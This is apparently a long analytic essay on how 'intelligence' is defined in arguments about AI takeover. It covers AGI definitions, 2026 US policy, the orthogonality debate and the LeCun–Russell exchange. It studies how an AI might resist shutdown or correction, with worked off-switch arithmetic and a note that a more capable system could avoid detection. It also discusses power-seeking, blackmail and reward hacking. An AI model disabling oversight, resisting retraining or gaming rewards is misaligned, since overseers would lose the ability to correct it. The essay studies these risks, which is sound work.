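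In his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Searle argued that computers have no intelligence, beliefs or desires of their own, and that people merely treat them as if they did. He concluded that the danger Bostrom described is not real, because a machine with no psychology can't decide to rise up and kill us.

The obvious reply to Searle is that risk depends on what systems do. A chess program has no desire to win in Searle's sense, but it still beats the world champion. If a program with no real understanding chose actions that disabled a power grid, the blackout would be just as severe. Goldfeder and colleagues leave Searle's view aside for a related reason: no test could support or refute it. It is compatible with every behavioural result, so it gives us no reason to expect less capable behaviour from a system.

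Searle's view would matter for takeover if it implied that machines without understanding always fail at some task that a takeover requires. People could test that prediction about behaviour without settling what understanding is. His claim that computers have no desires also raises the question of whether a system can behave as though it had goals that nobody gave it. But moral questions, such as whether we could wrong an AI or hold it responsible for what it did, may well depend on whether it has a mind.

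### Whether current models are already AGI

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson's account for the university, they judge machines by the kind of evidence we use for people, which they sort into three levels. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They concluded that leading models had reached the first two levels, and that we don't require the third before calling a person intelligent.

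They also rejected several other requirements. A general intelligence can make mistakes, as people do, and it doesn't need a body. They gave the example of Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

A few weeks earlier, Hassabis had told an audience at Davos that AI systems were "nowhere near" AGI. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. He said the models still lacked several abilities, such as learning continuously and learning from a few examples. LeCun told another audience there that language models would never reach humanlike intelligence. But Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that AI was already starting to move past AGI towards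 superintelligence.

Everyone was talking about roughly the same systems. The San Diego scholars compare a model with an individual person, while Hassabis compares it with the best that people have ever done in every field. No human has general intelligence by his standard, since nobody combines Einstein's abilities with Mozart's. The scholars could accept every gap he lists and still call the models AGI, which means that much of this dispute is about how to define the term.

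AI systems have since proved hundreds of new mathematical results, which should count towards the scholars' third level. These proofs probably wouldn't be enough for Hassabis, who said in January that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than proving one.

The San Diego definition has limited bearing on takeover because its supporters say that autonomy is not part of intelligence, so a model that only answered questions could be AGI. Someone who accepts that AGI has arrived by this definition still has to ask whether these systems can act for long periods without help, and whether they could do so while people tried to stop them.

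### "Super Intelligence" in US government documents

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", that tells federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that a week earlier he had complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The order's stated reason is that today's systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence.

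"Super Intelligence" covers exactly what "AI" did, because the order defines it by pointing to the existing definition of AI in US law (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have defined, so a spam filter counts as Super Intelligence. The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), but it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

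The phrase about human-defined objectives fits the picture of AI as a tool. It is awkward for anyone worried about takeover because, read strictly, it excludes a system that has started pursuing an objective nobody gave it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, removed "human-defined" from its similar definition in 2023.

Not everyone has adopted the new term. Giella found both it and "artificial intelligence" on the websites of federal departments. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would use the new term only for models at or near superintelligence.

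### A bill to ban superintelligence

Six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, so how the bill defines these terms could determine who goes to prison.

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts, regardless of its other abilities. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Roll Call instead describe the bill as covering a system that "exceeds" human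 cognitive ability.

Whether a law uses "match" or "exceed" could determine whether the leading models are legal. Most researchers call a system that matches people across many domains AGI, and if the San Diego scholars are right, companies are already selling such systems. If the law used only "exceed", a court would have to decide whether a model must beat an average adult or the best specialists, and in how many fields.

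The part about disempowering humanity fits the danger better, because it covers narrow but deadly systems and requires no comparison with human test scores. But a regulator can't wait for a takeover to find out whether a system is capable of one, so the bill also bans systems with what it calls precursor characteristics. According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Testers can look for these in advance, but the capacity to deceive is so common that, taken literally, the ban would cover any chatbot that can write a convincing lie on request.

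An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have the government assess such systems rather than ban them. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes these systems as able to work for long stretches without human help, match or surpass human thinking in most fields, and possibly alter themselves to evade human control. Because a system must meet all these conditions, the definition excludes a brilliant model that only answers questions. It also excludes a narrow system that could escape human control, which the Sanders and Casar bill would cover.

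### A definition for judging takeover

Instrumental intelligence fits the takeover question best, because it concerns how well a system gets results, whether or not those results are good for people. Even under this definition, "more intelligent than humans" could mean better than one person or better than a government with all its staff and computers, at any number of tasks. A clear claim therefore specifies the tasks, the human opponents and the time available. Such a claim still describes only what a system can do, and power also depends on resources and position.

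| Definition | Do current systems meet it? | Bearing on takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | No, they far exceed people in only some domains | Includes the abilities people fear, but a narrower system might be enough |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 did not, in 2025 | The separate scores help more than the total |
| AGI (San Diego scholars) | Yes, from early 2026 | Small, because a system can qualify without any autonomy |
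| AGI (Hassabis) | No, as of January 2026 | A system could be dangerous long before it qualified |
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Probably not | More relevant to people's gradual loss of economic influence |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No threshold, and nobody can compute the exact score | The idea of achieving goals is useful, but the weights favour simple environments |
| Efficiency at learning (Chollet) | To a degree; Hassabis still saw a gap in January 2026 | Matters in new situations, though slow learners can also be dangerous |
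| SAI (Goldfeder and colleagues) | No, if LeCun is right about the limits of language models | Would include the ability to learn every skill a takeover needs |
| Literal intelligence (Searle) | No, and no computer program could | None, unless it predicts a difference in behaviour |
| Super Intelligence (executive order) | Yes, including spam filters | None |
| Superintelligence (Sanders and Casar bill) | Depends on "match" or "exceed" | The part about disempowering humanity is directly relevant but hard to test |

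## Checking whether the argument keeps one meaning of intelligence

Banks lend money and the Thames has two banks, but it would be a mistake to conclude that people can borrow from the Thames, because "bank" has two meanings. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say that the standard argument for existential risk from AI makes this mistake with the word "intelligence". They set out the argument roughly as follows:

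1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The two philosophers think each premise is true if we read it charitably. They object that the charitable readings use "intelligence" in two different senses, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

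### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The second premise shortens the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) stated more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*. He wrote that more or less any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal is a step towards something else. He imagined an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and another whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in existence. By "intelligence" he meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

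The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent goal of becoming stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis can hold even if there are objective moral truths. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning. Similarly, a system could be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense but lack whatever else it would need to recognise moral truths.

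The thesis is about which systems are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Armstrong made a slightly stronger claim in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist and that people could build them. Even this doesn't show what people are likely to build. Almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, but office documents rarely are, because people write them to say something. Someone who argues that AI will almost certainly be hostile because few possible goals are good for humans is assuming, in effect, that developers choose goals at random.

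Developers may still fail to give an AI the goals they want, but that needs a separate argument. Bostrom begins one by saying that it would be easier to create an AI whose goal is to count grains of sand than one with human-like values. This was natural to expect if programmers had to write the goals by hand, but it is less obvious for models that learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

Critics also confuse what is possible with what is likely. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that anyone who accepts the "practical version" of the thesis can't regard education as a means of moral improvement. But education could improve most people even though a well-educated torturer is possible. The thesis in its original form only rules out a guarantee that greater intelligence brings better goals. *Will artificial agents pursue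 power by default?* (2025) similarly says that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare, or about anything else in particular.

### The charge that "intelligence" changes its meaning

According to Müller and Cannon, the first premise is about general intelligence. Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence describes human abilities to a greater degree. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, so a superintelligence should be able to do this too, and probably better. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, which covers finding ways to reach a goal but not questioning the goal.

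Müller and Cannon anticipate and rightly reject the obvious reply that, since general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, whatever is true of instrumental intelligence must be true of any system with general intelligence. People of any height can be unable to swim, and every lifeguard has a height, but it doesn't follow that a lifeguard could be unable to swim, because being a lifeguard involves more than having a height. Similarly, general intelligence might include something that rules out certain goals.

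Their main example is an imaginary program, a vastly improved version of DeepMind's AlphaGo, whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. People who warn about AI expect such a program to have thoughts like these:

- It could win by bribing its opponent, so it should rob a bank to get the money.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- Killing all humans would improve its chances.

People who argue that AI might take over don't seem to expect a Go-playing program to conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. This limit seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon, who ask why a program that can reason its way from playing Go to robbing a bank wouldn't also reason about ethics.

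The real AlphaGo can only play Go, and nobody fears that it will take over. Defenders of the argument therefore have to choose between a program confined to its game, which can have any goal but is no threat, and one that can deal with things outside the game, which is a threat but ought to be able to question its goal. Müller and Cannon still accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they admit that there may be a sound argument they haven't considered.

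### Häggström's reply

Müller and Cannon look at four ways to defend the idea that a generally intelligent system could keep a terrible goal. Perhaps it can't reflect on its goals, or it can but doesn't, or it reflects but never revises them, or it revises them but doesn't act on the revision. They reject all four because people sometimes do reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly. Häggström, a mathematician, answers each in turn:

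1. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals. It exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest, and ethics is one of them.
2. He thinks that it would reflect on its instrumental goals all the time, since choosing good ones is part of being intelligent. How often it would question its final goal is an open question, and the answer may depend on its design.
3. He expects it to revise its final goal rarely or never. A system that wonders whether to give up paperclips and protect ecosystems needs a standard for comparing the two. Its standard is its present goal, and it will usually get more paperclips by keeping that goal.
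4. He rules out a system that revises its goals without acting on the revision, because a system's goal, as he uses the word, is whatever it acts to achieve.

The third answer matters most, and it allows for exceptions. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maximiser changes its goal to protecting ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser agrees because changing its goal will result in more paperclips than keeping it.

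Since even this decision serves the original goal, Häggström argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. This kind of intelligence makes a system dangerous because it includes every ability that helps the system achieve its goal, and it can be combined with any goal.

He also finds an ambiguity in the Go example. Calling a thought "accessible" to a program could mean that the program can consider it or that the program can conclude it is true. A superintelligence could consider every thought on the list. But greater intelligence makes it harder to reach false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "more likely to win at Go", it is false that keeping a promise is always better, so the program won't believe it. If "better" means "more in keeping with the Ten Commandments", the program may well agree but have no reason to care.

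This is a good answer to the complaint that the line is arbitrary. A program that works out what would help it win may study banks, human psychology and even ethics, since people's moral beliefs help to predict who will try to stop it. But it can do this without considering whether winning is worthwhile. Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who follows orders, and general intelligence to a general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Yet everything the general does here serves the goal of winning the war. She would go beyond instrumental intelligence only if she asked whether the war was worth winning.

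"General intelligence" in their argument combines broad ability, an understanding of ethics, and a disposition to act on that understanding. The first premise requires broad ability, which probably brings some understanding of ethics. The second premise requires only that a system could lack the disposition to act on that understanding. The premises are consistent unless broad ability and understanding produce the disposition. So the argument can keep one meaning of "intelligence", although people who state it loosely may change the meaning.

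### Whether a system would keep its goal

Häggström's reply depends on how he defines "goal". The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that protecting ecosystems was more worthwhile and switch. Häggström answered that such a system would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, only of maximising them until it found something worthier. By this definition, a system with a fixed final goal won't be argued out of it, but the definition doesn't show that any real system has such a goal. Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular.

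Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, question whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. Suppose she paints all day but doesn't press it. She works towards her goal on the first day, and by the second, when she stops painting, she no longer has that goal. They conclude that she never fails to take a necessary means to a goal she has at the time.

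In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic replies that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows her choice will prevent it. This seems right if wanting a blue wall means wanting the wall to end up blue, whatever she comes to want later. But an agent might care about a goal only while it has that goal, in which case losing the goal would not matter to it.

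The definition of rationality doesn't determine which kind of agent a trained system resembles, because that depends on the system. Southan and colleagues accept that a system could keep its goals for other reasons. In the same discussion, one of them says that the paper has "a narrow target" and doesn't deny that an AI might be built to care about its goals in the way that makes it resist changes to them.

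### Where the reply depends on moral truth

Häggström assumes that a system has no standard for judging its goals except the goals themselves. That assumption would be false if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent system would discover and obey. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) connects this idea with a Kantian tradition in which more rational beings understand morality better and are better able to act on it.

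As Häggström points out, three things would have to be true together:

- There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent system can learn them (he calls this moral cognitivism).
- Any such system that knows them will act on them (moral internalism).

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it is true, his defence of the standard argument mostly fails. If any part is false, a superintelligence could pursue a terrible goal because there is no moral truth, because it can't find that truth, or because it finds it and isn't motivated by it.

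The third part is the most doubtful. Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still have no desire to do what they recommend. In a 2020 survey he cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the same people answered both questions, between 6% and 41% of them favoured both.

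Even these figures probably overstate the support for what Häggström has in mind. Dung explains that many internalists allow other motives to outweigh the moral one, or say that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. Strict internalists say that someone who is unmoved by the words "killing is wrong" isn't making a genuine moral judgement. This is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it doesn't rule out a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. A strict internalist would conclude only that the machine hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

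Müller and Cannon recognise that a defender could rescue the argument by assuming that AI would have moral insight without moral motivation. They reply that this assumption would need a substantial defence, and that anyone who made it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. The first point is fair, but the opposite assumption, that moral insight brings motivation, needs a defence just as much. The second is less damaging than it sounds, because the question is whether the danger exists, whichever premise supports that conclusion.

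Humans might not be safe even if machines did what is morally right. Suppose the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are surely not the most efficient way to turn matter into pleasure, so a superintelligence that acted morally might replace us with something more efficient. Bostrom discusses this possibility in his 2014 book and suggests keeping the Milky Way for ourselves and giving up the rest of the accessible universe.

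Häggström doubts the Tall Order but doesn't claim to refute it, and thinks we should give it some probability. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10% if the Tall Order were false and zero if it were true. Someone who thought the Tall Order 20% likely to be true would put the overall risk at 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. So the possibility of self-correcting machines lowers the risk, but not by much unless we are very confident in the Tall Order.

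One position between the two extremes is that a system that revises its goals might settle on one of a few stable sets of values, depending on where it started. Häggström, who credits this idea to Armstrong, says developers would then need to find out which starting points lead to good ones.

### Whether intelligence brings values with it

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues against the orthogonality thesis without relying on moral truth. He says real intelligence can't be separated from values, because an intelligent system needs values to decide what is worth thinking about.

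A game of chess offers about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30^60, or around 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and the world outside chess offers far more possibilities. This difficulty is a version of the frame problem, the problem of working out what is relevant without first considering everything. According to Heylighen, animals solve it with values that evolved along with their knowledge. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it has worked out whether the berry is poisonous.

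Heylighen thinks that language models solve the problem by learning what people would plausibly write next, and absorb human values in the process. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will choose something like "morally wrong", because people usually complete it that way. He sees zero probability that a model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible will suggest using human flesh. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models.

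The argument uses "values" to mean both systematic preferences and ethical values. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, and an intelligent system may well need these to direct its attention, but they don't have to be ethical. The best chess programs avoid examining 10^88 sequences by learning which positions tend to lead to victory. These learned preferences direct the programs' attention extremely well, and all of them serve the single goal of winning. So a system can handle a huge number of possibilities without sharing any human values, at least in a closed game. Heylighen could reply that an open world is different, but he would need evidence that only human-like values work there.

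His account of language models faces a similar difficulty. People also write thrillers, so a good predictor must be able to continue a murderer's speech as well as a priest's. If the sentence about killing innocent people appears in the murderer's speech, its likely ending changes, although the model and its abilities stay the same. A model learns about many people's values from human writing, and later training and the user's instructions help determine which of those values guide its behaviour.

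Heylighen himself makes several concessions that are hard to reconcile with the claim that intelligence and values are inseparable. He says that models have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values. He accepts that a model trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and he wants developers to train models not to do this. He also finds it reassuring that developers can retrain models that behave badly. But if developers can change a model's values while leaving its abilities largely intact, the two are separable in practice, and someone else could change the values for the worse.

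Training by reward gives further evidence that intelligence and goals are separate. Dung says that developers can train a system to become excellent at maximising almost any reward, including meaningless ones. Video-game programs have learned to move in endless circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. Heylighen agrees that such "reward hacking" is a problem and that it gets worse when developers push a system harder towards a single measure. Since developers now train language models partly by rewarding finished tasks, we can't assume that the values a model learned from its original training text will survive this later training.

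This evidence is also limited, because game programs are narrow and Dung leaves open whether developers could produce very broad abilities whatever reward they chose. A system's reward also doesn't reliably show its goal, since a system trained to collect points may have learned habits that usually earn points. Dung also describes a related but more testable view than Heylighen's. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that sensitivity to ethical considerations may be so bound up with other kinds of learning that removing it would seriously damage a system's general intelligence. Researchers could test this by training capable models towards bad goals and measuring how much ability they lose. If the loss were always large, a hostile superintelligence would be possible in principle but very hard to build.

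Heylighen's best evidence is therefore about which goals are likely. Models trained on human writing usually give decent answers, and he cites research in which their moral reasoning improved along with their general reasoning. That is a reason to expect fewer bizarre goals than if goals were chosen at random. But good answers to moral dilemmas mainly show that a model understands ethics, which everyone in this dispute expects a superintelligence to do.

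### Rewriting the argument without "intelligent"

A reader can avoid the whole problem by replacing "intelligent" with "able to achieve its goals against opposition" in both premises:

1. AI that is able to achieve its goals against human opposition is a realistic prospect.
2. Any level of this ability can go with more or less any goals, including goals that would be disastrous for people.
3. So there is some risk that AI will achieve goals that are disastrous for people.

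*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) similarly states the argument in terms of powerful optimisation. One of its premises is that people can prevent the harm either by aligning the system's goals perfectly or by restricting what it can do.

The new version has one meaning throughout, and it also covers dangerous systems that fall short of superintelligence. But the rewriting has a price. "People would be unable to control it" has disappeared from the first premise because the new phrase nearly implies it, so the claim that such a system is a realistic prospect now has to carry much more weight. And "some risk" could mean one in three or one in a billion. To get from there to a risk worth acting on, someone has to provide evidence on several points:

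- **Ability.** Which human opponents could the system defeat, at what tasks, and how soon will developers be able to build it?
- **Goals.** Does the system pursue anything consistently when circumstances change, or does it only do what each user asks?
- **Content.** How often do the training methods that developers really use produce goals that people didn't intend, and how harmful are those goals?
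- **Persistence.** Does the system keep such a goal when it understands that people object, and when they try to retrain it?
- **Conflict.** Would pursuing the goal lead the system to take power from people, or could it get what it wants without doing so?
- **Safeguards.** Would people notice the problem and still be able to restrict the system or correct it?

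## Whether greater intelligence leads to dominance

A system could be better than people at achieving its goals without ruling over them. LeCun has called equating intelligence with dominance the main fallacy in the debate about existential risk from AI. But "dominance" can mean three things, and his objection deals mainly with one of them. It can be a motive, when someone wants to rule for its own sake. It can be a means, when ruling, or at least being impossible to stop, helps with some other goal. Or it can be an outcome, when one side decides what happens to the other without having tried to gain that power.

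People dominate chimpanzees, although hardly anyone has a drive to rule them. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that the fate of the planet depends on people rather than chimpanzees because of human abilities. People cleared forests because they wanted timber and farmland, and chimpanzees now live where people leave room for them. So even proof that AI will not want to dominate would not show that people will stay in charge.

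### The case against a drive to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because of their evolutionary history. Among our often violent primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals rise in rank and have more offspring. But intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate, they wrote, "any more than horns do". Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and AI systems never went through natural selection.

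Zador and LeCun draw some of their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. The elephant example supports this quite well, since males and females are presumably about equally intelligent.

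LeCun later gave a human example on Twitter. Politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, but the leader still makes the decisions, and most of the staff have no desire to take over. He predicted that we will design AI to be like these employees. The example shows that intelligent people don't always want power. But staff also obey because an adviser who tried to seize power would usually fail and lose the job. Occasionally one succeeds, as Stalin did by building up his power as General Secretary, a post that his colleagues had regarded as administrative. LeCun's prediction also assumes that developers can reliably choose a system's motives.

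Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had made a similar case. He said that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that goals are "extraneous" to intelligence. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, which people who fear a takeover use to argue their case. Both sides therefore agree that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to rule, and if they are right, it doesn't bring kindness or obedience either.

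Zador and LeCun's point about evolution is also weaker than it looks, because a system that didn't evolve could still get a survival instinct in another way. Language models, for example, learn from the writing of people who have one. A system might also protect itself without any such instinct if doing so helped with its task.

### Russell's coffee robot

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell, Zador, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others argued about it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) preserves the exchange. A commenter, Elliot Olds, began by pointing out that people who worry about AI seeking power rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power and survival help with almost any goal. They don't assume that AI will want power for its own sake. An AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible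 on the stock market would resist a shutdown because it can't make money while it is off.

In a simple example from Russell, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it does so, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's optimal policy, the rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected reward, is to press the button, however small the chance of a shutdown. This is true even though nobody has given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

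In a milder version, the robot can only disable its own off-switch. Suppose that delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1 and that there is a 0.05 chance someone switches the robot off first. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.95. If it can disable the switch without losing any reward, it gets 1 for certain, so the optimal policy is to disable it. If disabling the switch reduces the reward by 0.1, the robot would get only 0.9 that way, so the optimal policy is to leave the switch alone.

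In general, let V be the value at stake, p the chance of a shutdown and c the cost of disabling the switch. Disabling is better when

V − c > (1 − p) × V

which simplifies to c < p × V. The break-even cost is therefore the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the value at stake. For a coffee worth 1, that is 0.05. For a coffee worth 100, it is 5, so a cost of 0.1 no longer protects the switch.

| Value of the coffee | Cost of disabling the switch | Expected reward if the robot leaves it | Reward if the robot disables it | Optimal policy |
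|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | Disable |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | Leave |
| 100 | 0.1 | 95 | 99.9 | Disable |
| 100 | 6 | 95 | 94 | Leave |

LeCun's first reply was that the robot no longer has a reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. This follows from the rule, because V is then zero and the robot will leave the switch alone if tampering with it has any downside. But the reply doesn't help with a task that never ends, such as making money on the stock market, because the robot always has something to lose by being switched off.

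Zador doubted that attacking people would be optimal, since they might retaliate. To include this in the calculation, let q be the chance that tampering with the switch leads people to destroy the robot before it delivers. The expected reward is (1 − q) × V for tampering and (1 − p) × V for leaving the switch alone, so tampering is better only if q is smaller than p. If q is 0.2 and p is 0.05, the robot should leave the switch alone whether the coffee is worth 1 or 100. Retaliation is therefore a more reliable deterrent than a fixed penalty, because the expected loss grows with the value of the coffee. But it works only while the robot would probably get caught, and a more capable system would be better at avoiding detection.

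Zador added that an omnipotent robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put a force field around its off-switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

### Whether designers will install the right penalties

LeCun's main answer was that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He compared it to building cars without brakes. In the coffee example, he is right that the remedy is simple. A penalty larger than V protects the switch whatever the chance of a shutdown, p, because p can't exceed 1. Russell claimed only that the robot he had described, which faced no penalty, would press the button.

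They disagree about whether designers will reliably write the right penalties and install them in real systems, not about the mathematics or whether machines have an urge to dominate.

A penalty covers only what the designer thought of. Suppose the coffee is worth 100 and the designer sets a penalty of 200 for touching the switch. If the robot loses 0.1 by locking the human out of the kitchen, it can still get 99.9 instead of 95. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there are too many such caveats to list, and that companies have strong incentives to make money from AI before it is safe enough.

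LeCun expected designers to miss some problems, so he also wanted a way to add terms to the objective later. He argued that this would be much easier than correcting people or corporations, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. But the break-even rule applies to corrections too. If a new term would make the robot fetch less coffee, its present objective gives it a reason to prevent the change. Developers also can't edit a language model's goals directly, so they mostly retrain it and test whether the retraining worked.

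LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from Facebook, where LeCun worked. LeCun said that designers correct objectives when bad effects emerge, and that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that the company had still put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both are right about what happened. The example suggests that wrong objectives are common even when nobody is being stupid, and that companies can fix them when the system doesn't resist, but it provides no evidence about systems that do resist.

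LeCun also suggested that a second machine, built solely to neutralise a dangerous one, would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialists beat generalists. Bengio, summarising the debate, inferred from one of Russell's remarks that these guard machines might have faulty goals of their own, as well as weapons. LeCun compared them to police whose jurisdiction covers only other machines. Such a guard could help, but its designers would have to give it the right objective, and whether they can do that is in dispute.

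He also argued that goals adopted as a means to something else are much weaker than built-in drives. If they weren't, he asked, why don't orangutans try to dominate? The break-even rule gives a possible answer. A solitary animal that lives mostly on fruit has little to gain from ruling others and could get badly hurt trying, so even an orangutan that weighed the gains and risks perfectly might not try.

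Near the end, LeCun said that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell countered with climate change, which he blamed on fossil-fuel companies pursuing profit, though nobody had created them to endanger humanity. LeCun then suggested they agreed that designers can't predict every consequence of an objective, so they must be able to update it and should do so when problems appear. He thought they might differ only over the risk of accidentally building a system with enough power to threaten humanity and a bad objective that people couldn't change. Bengio wondered whether LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success but Russell would not. If so, part of the disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable.

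Russell proposes making machines uncertain about what people want instead of giving them fixed objectives. Suppose a machine thinks there is a 90% chance that its plan is worth 1 to people and a 10% chance that it is worth −5. If it disables its off-switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If it leaves the switch to a person who will press it only when the plan is harmful, the expected value is 0.9, so the machine has a reason to keep the switch. This works only if the machine cares about what people want and trusts their judgement. Designers still have to ensure both, but they no longer have to list every forbidden action.

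### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Russell gave his coffee robot a single goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies what optimal policies do across many possible goals. It uses Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states and rules for how each action moves the agent between them. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible.

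They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their measure of an agent's power in state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- R(s) is the reward for being in s. They subtract it because the agent gets it whatever it does next.
- V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from s onwards.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward loses value by this factor for each step the agent has to wait.
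- The average runs over a range of reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end can only stay there, so its power is 1/2, the average value of one random number. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two random numbers.

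An agent that accepts shutdown can't reach any other state. If it could instead stay on and settle in one of three other states, and each of the four outcomes were equally likely to have the highest reward, staying on would be optimal for three-quarters of the reward functions. With 999 alternatives to shutdown, the share would be 99.9%.

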